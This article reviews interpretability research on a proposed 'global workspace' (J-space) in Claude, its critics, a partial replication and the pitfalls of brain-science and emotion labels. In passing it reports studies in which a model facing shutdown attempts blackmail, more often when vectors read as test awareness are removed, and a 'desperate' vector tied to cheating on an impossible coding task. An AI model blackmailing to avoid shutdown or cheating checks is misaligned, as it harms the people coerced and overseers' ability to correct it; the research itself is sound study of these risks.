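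The results on reasoning are the strongest. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers swapped the hidden step, "spider", for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The researchers also built directions for the hidden steps without using the lens, then split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainders, which contained most of the variance, changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space part fixed. A small part of the activation seems to account for most of the effect on this kind of reasoning.

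Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token across most of the workspace layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

### What "workspace" is supposed to mean

Gurnee and colleagues mean that the model can report the contents of J-space, keep them active when told to, reason with them and use them for many tasks, while routine processing goes on without them. They also describe some structural similarities. J-space has meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, it holds few ideas at once, and later components respond to it unusually strongly. They do not claim that Claude has the separate processors or feedback loops that the theory describes in the brain, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

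Part of the similarity comes from the method. A J-lens vector is defined as one that affects later words across many contexts, so one would expect it to change what the model reports, as the researchers acknowledge. The finding that the same vectors also carry hidden steps of reasoning is more informative, because the definition does not guarantee it.

The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks is less secure. The researchers suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't depend on J-space, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it. When they removed J-space content, performance fell sharply on translation but not on MMLU, which few people would have predicted from the words "flexible" and "automatic". They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need J-space.

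The theory also predicts "ignition", the sudden point at which the brain settles on one interpretation. To look for it, the researchers fed Claude blends of two country names. Activations in the early layers changed gradually with the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, they switched sharply from one country to the other. The switch appeared in the activations as a whole, though slightly sooner in J-space. Activation plateaus could produce the same sharp switch without a workspace.

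### What the invited commentators think

Anthropic published three invited commentaries on the study. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the brain theory, are the most enthusiastic and call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They think information is conscious simply by being in the workspace, so this could in principle happen in a machine. They still see important differences from humans, since Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and its activity stops when it has nothing to process. They also wanted better evidence of ignition, which the experiment with blended names partly provided.

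Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three claims that "workspace" can blur together:

- Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
- Those representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms for getting in and for affecting the rest of the model.
- The stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, with specialised modules that all receive the same information.

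They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. The study doesn't establish the third, although they don't object to the name. They are cautious partly because the lens selects vectors with wide influence. Some of those vectors might help with arithmetic and others with creative writing, through separate mechanisms, but averaging over them could make them look like one system.

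Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a working memory for intermediate results and considers the comparison with the brain the least interesting part of the study. With two junior researchers, Nanda also tried to replicate it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swap the word the model is about to report | Weak effect in the expected direction |
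| Tell the model to think about something while copying text | Moderate success |
| Find separate bands of layers | Similar, but less distinct |
| Swap concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Swap the hidden step in a factual question | Worked, but swapping the final answer always worked better |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The failures may come from errors or from the weaker model. The result on factual questions matters more because it has another possible explanation. "France" and "Paris" might share a general component of Frenchness, so swapping "France" for another country would partly swap the answer too. In Claude, swapping the hidden step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation. The explanation could still be true for Qwen.

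The commentators also disagree about how much the supposed workspace holds. The researchers usually found about 25 active J-lens vectors, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache think 25 is too high, because several words can describe one idea. Later tests supported their view, as only about six unrelated words from a list were present at a time. Butlin and colleagues worry that the lens may undercount, because it can miss ideas that no single token expresses.

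They disagree most deeply about consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of subjective experience to dissolve once scientists can explain how conscious information is processed. Butlin and colleagues treat it as a separate question. They call the study the most significant evidence from interpretability research of consciousness in language models, but they remain highly uncertain, partly because a living body might be necessary. They also doubt that J-space content amounts to good or bad experience, since thinking that something is bad does not itself feel bad. Nanda says the study did little to change their own view of whether models are conscious.

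### How a borrowed name can mislead

When part of a model is named after something in brain science, readers may assume it has every function the name implies, even if researchers have tested only a few. "Workspace" suggests competing modules, and "salience network" would suggest a system that detects important events and prepares a response to them. Finding that activity along a direction in a model rises with the stakes would support the claim about detection but leave the claim about preparing a response untested. In brain science, the "pain matrix" kept its name for years partly because few experiments included anything other than pain.

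A familiar name can also make people stop looking for other explanations. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-lens vectors while Claude described its own experience, and its language became detached and mechanical. Its descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way, for example when it wrote about someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years. A general loss of the ability to write about experience would explain both changes. Someone who thinks of J-space as the model's form of conscious access might miss this explanation and conclude that the model had lost access to its inner states.

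Their blackmail experiment has a similar problem. In the scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. When the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which they interpret as representing awareness of being tested, blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that removing these vectors also makes the model less likely to write those words, and that what it has written affects what it does next. The same objection applies to steering with arousal, which changes the words that begin a refusal.

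Some names suggest a mechanism when the evidence is only a correlation. In Sun and colleagues' map, a parcel labelled "Contradiction Analysis" responds to words such as "not". The parcel might help the model find contradictions, or it might only respond to negation, which is common in texts that contain contradictions. The word "Analysis" suggests the first explanation. To test which is right, researchers could compare the parcel's response to contradictions without negative words, such as "the shop is open" and "the shop is closed", with its response to negative sentences that contradict nothing.

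### What borrowing is good for

The best argument for borrowing from brain science is that its researchers have spent decades designing tests for problems that also arise in language models. Dehaene and Naccache suggested several, and some led to new experiments on Claude. In one, the model read a passage that implied France without naming it. It then had to name the implied country in one task and a different country in another. Removing the "France" vector at early workspace layers hardly affected the first task, but in the second the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. This resembles how the prefrontal cortex holds back an automatic response, and the researchers might not have thought to look for it without the theory.

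Another test adapts experiments in which people or animals learn that one event predicts another after a delay. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words between them. In preliminary results, removing J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

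Both predictions were useful because they could have failed. The comparison of capacities was a less strict test, because when twenty-five items did not match the human figure, Dehaene and Naccache could keep the parallel by counting ideas instead of words. Later data supported that change, but a match is weaker evidence for a theory when the measure changes after the first result.

The most important experimental design in the search for salience, comparing good, neutral and bad outcomes, already comes from brain science. Researchers can use it without assuming that a model has dopamine neurons or an insula. The workspace theory could supply another test. Researchers could have a model answer the parent's question about ibuprofen in one run and translate it into French in another, using the Jacobian lens to check for words such as "danger" in both. If J-space holds what the model needs for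 its current task, these words should appear mainly when it has to give advice. A signal that tracks the stakes described in the text should be equally strong in both cases.

### Should emotion words go too?

Descriptions of what the vectors do in the model may be better labels than emotion words, because training may adapt a representation learned from human writing to a purpose with no close human equivalent. Based on the impossible programming task, for instance, one could describe Claude's "desperate" vector as tracking repeated failure when no legitimate solution is available. The Tylenol test suggests that "estimate of danger" might be more accurate than "afraid". Such descriptions identify what to measure without implying that the model suffers.

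Describing a vector by its function can also go beyond the evidence, as using an emotion word can. One proposal is that negative emotion vectors reflect conflicts between constraints on a model's output, such as instructions to be helpful, to be honest and never to refuse. This is plausible for the impossible programming task, where the model can't both follow the rules and pass. It explains the Tylenol result less well, because a larger overdose makes the right answer more urgent without obviously making the instructions conflict. The label "constraint signals" is untested, as are the emotion labels.

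Emotion words also reflect how researchers found the vectors. Anthropic built the "desperate" vector from stories about desperate characters, and the name gave researchers reason to test it in situations where a desperate person might cheat or resort to blackmail. An emotion word is less useful when it covers several mechanisms. "Desperation" fits all the related features in Claude Haiku 4.5, but only one of them led to blackmail when researchers steered with it, so a safety researcher can't tell from the word which feature to monitor.

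A practical compromise is to name a direction after the data that produced it and list its measured effects separately. The pain axis would then be called the "pain-minus-controls direction". That name is clumsy, but it makes clear that the direction was measured against controls, and its similarity to fear depended heavily on which controls were used.
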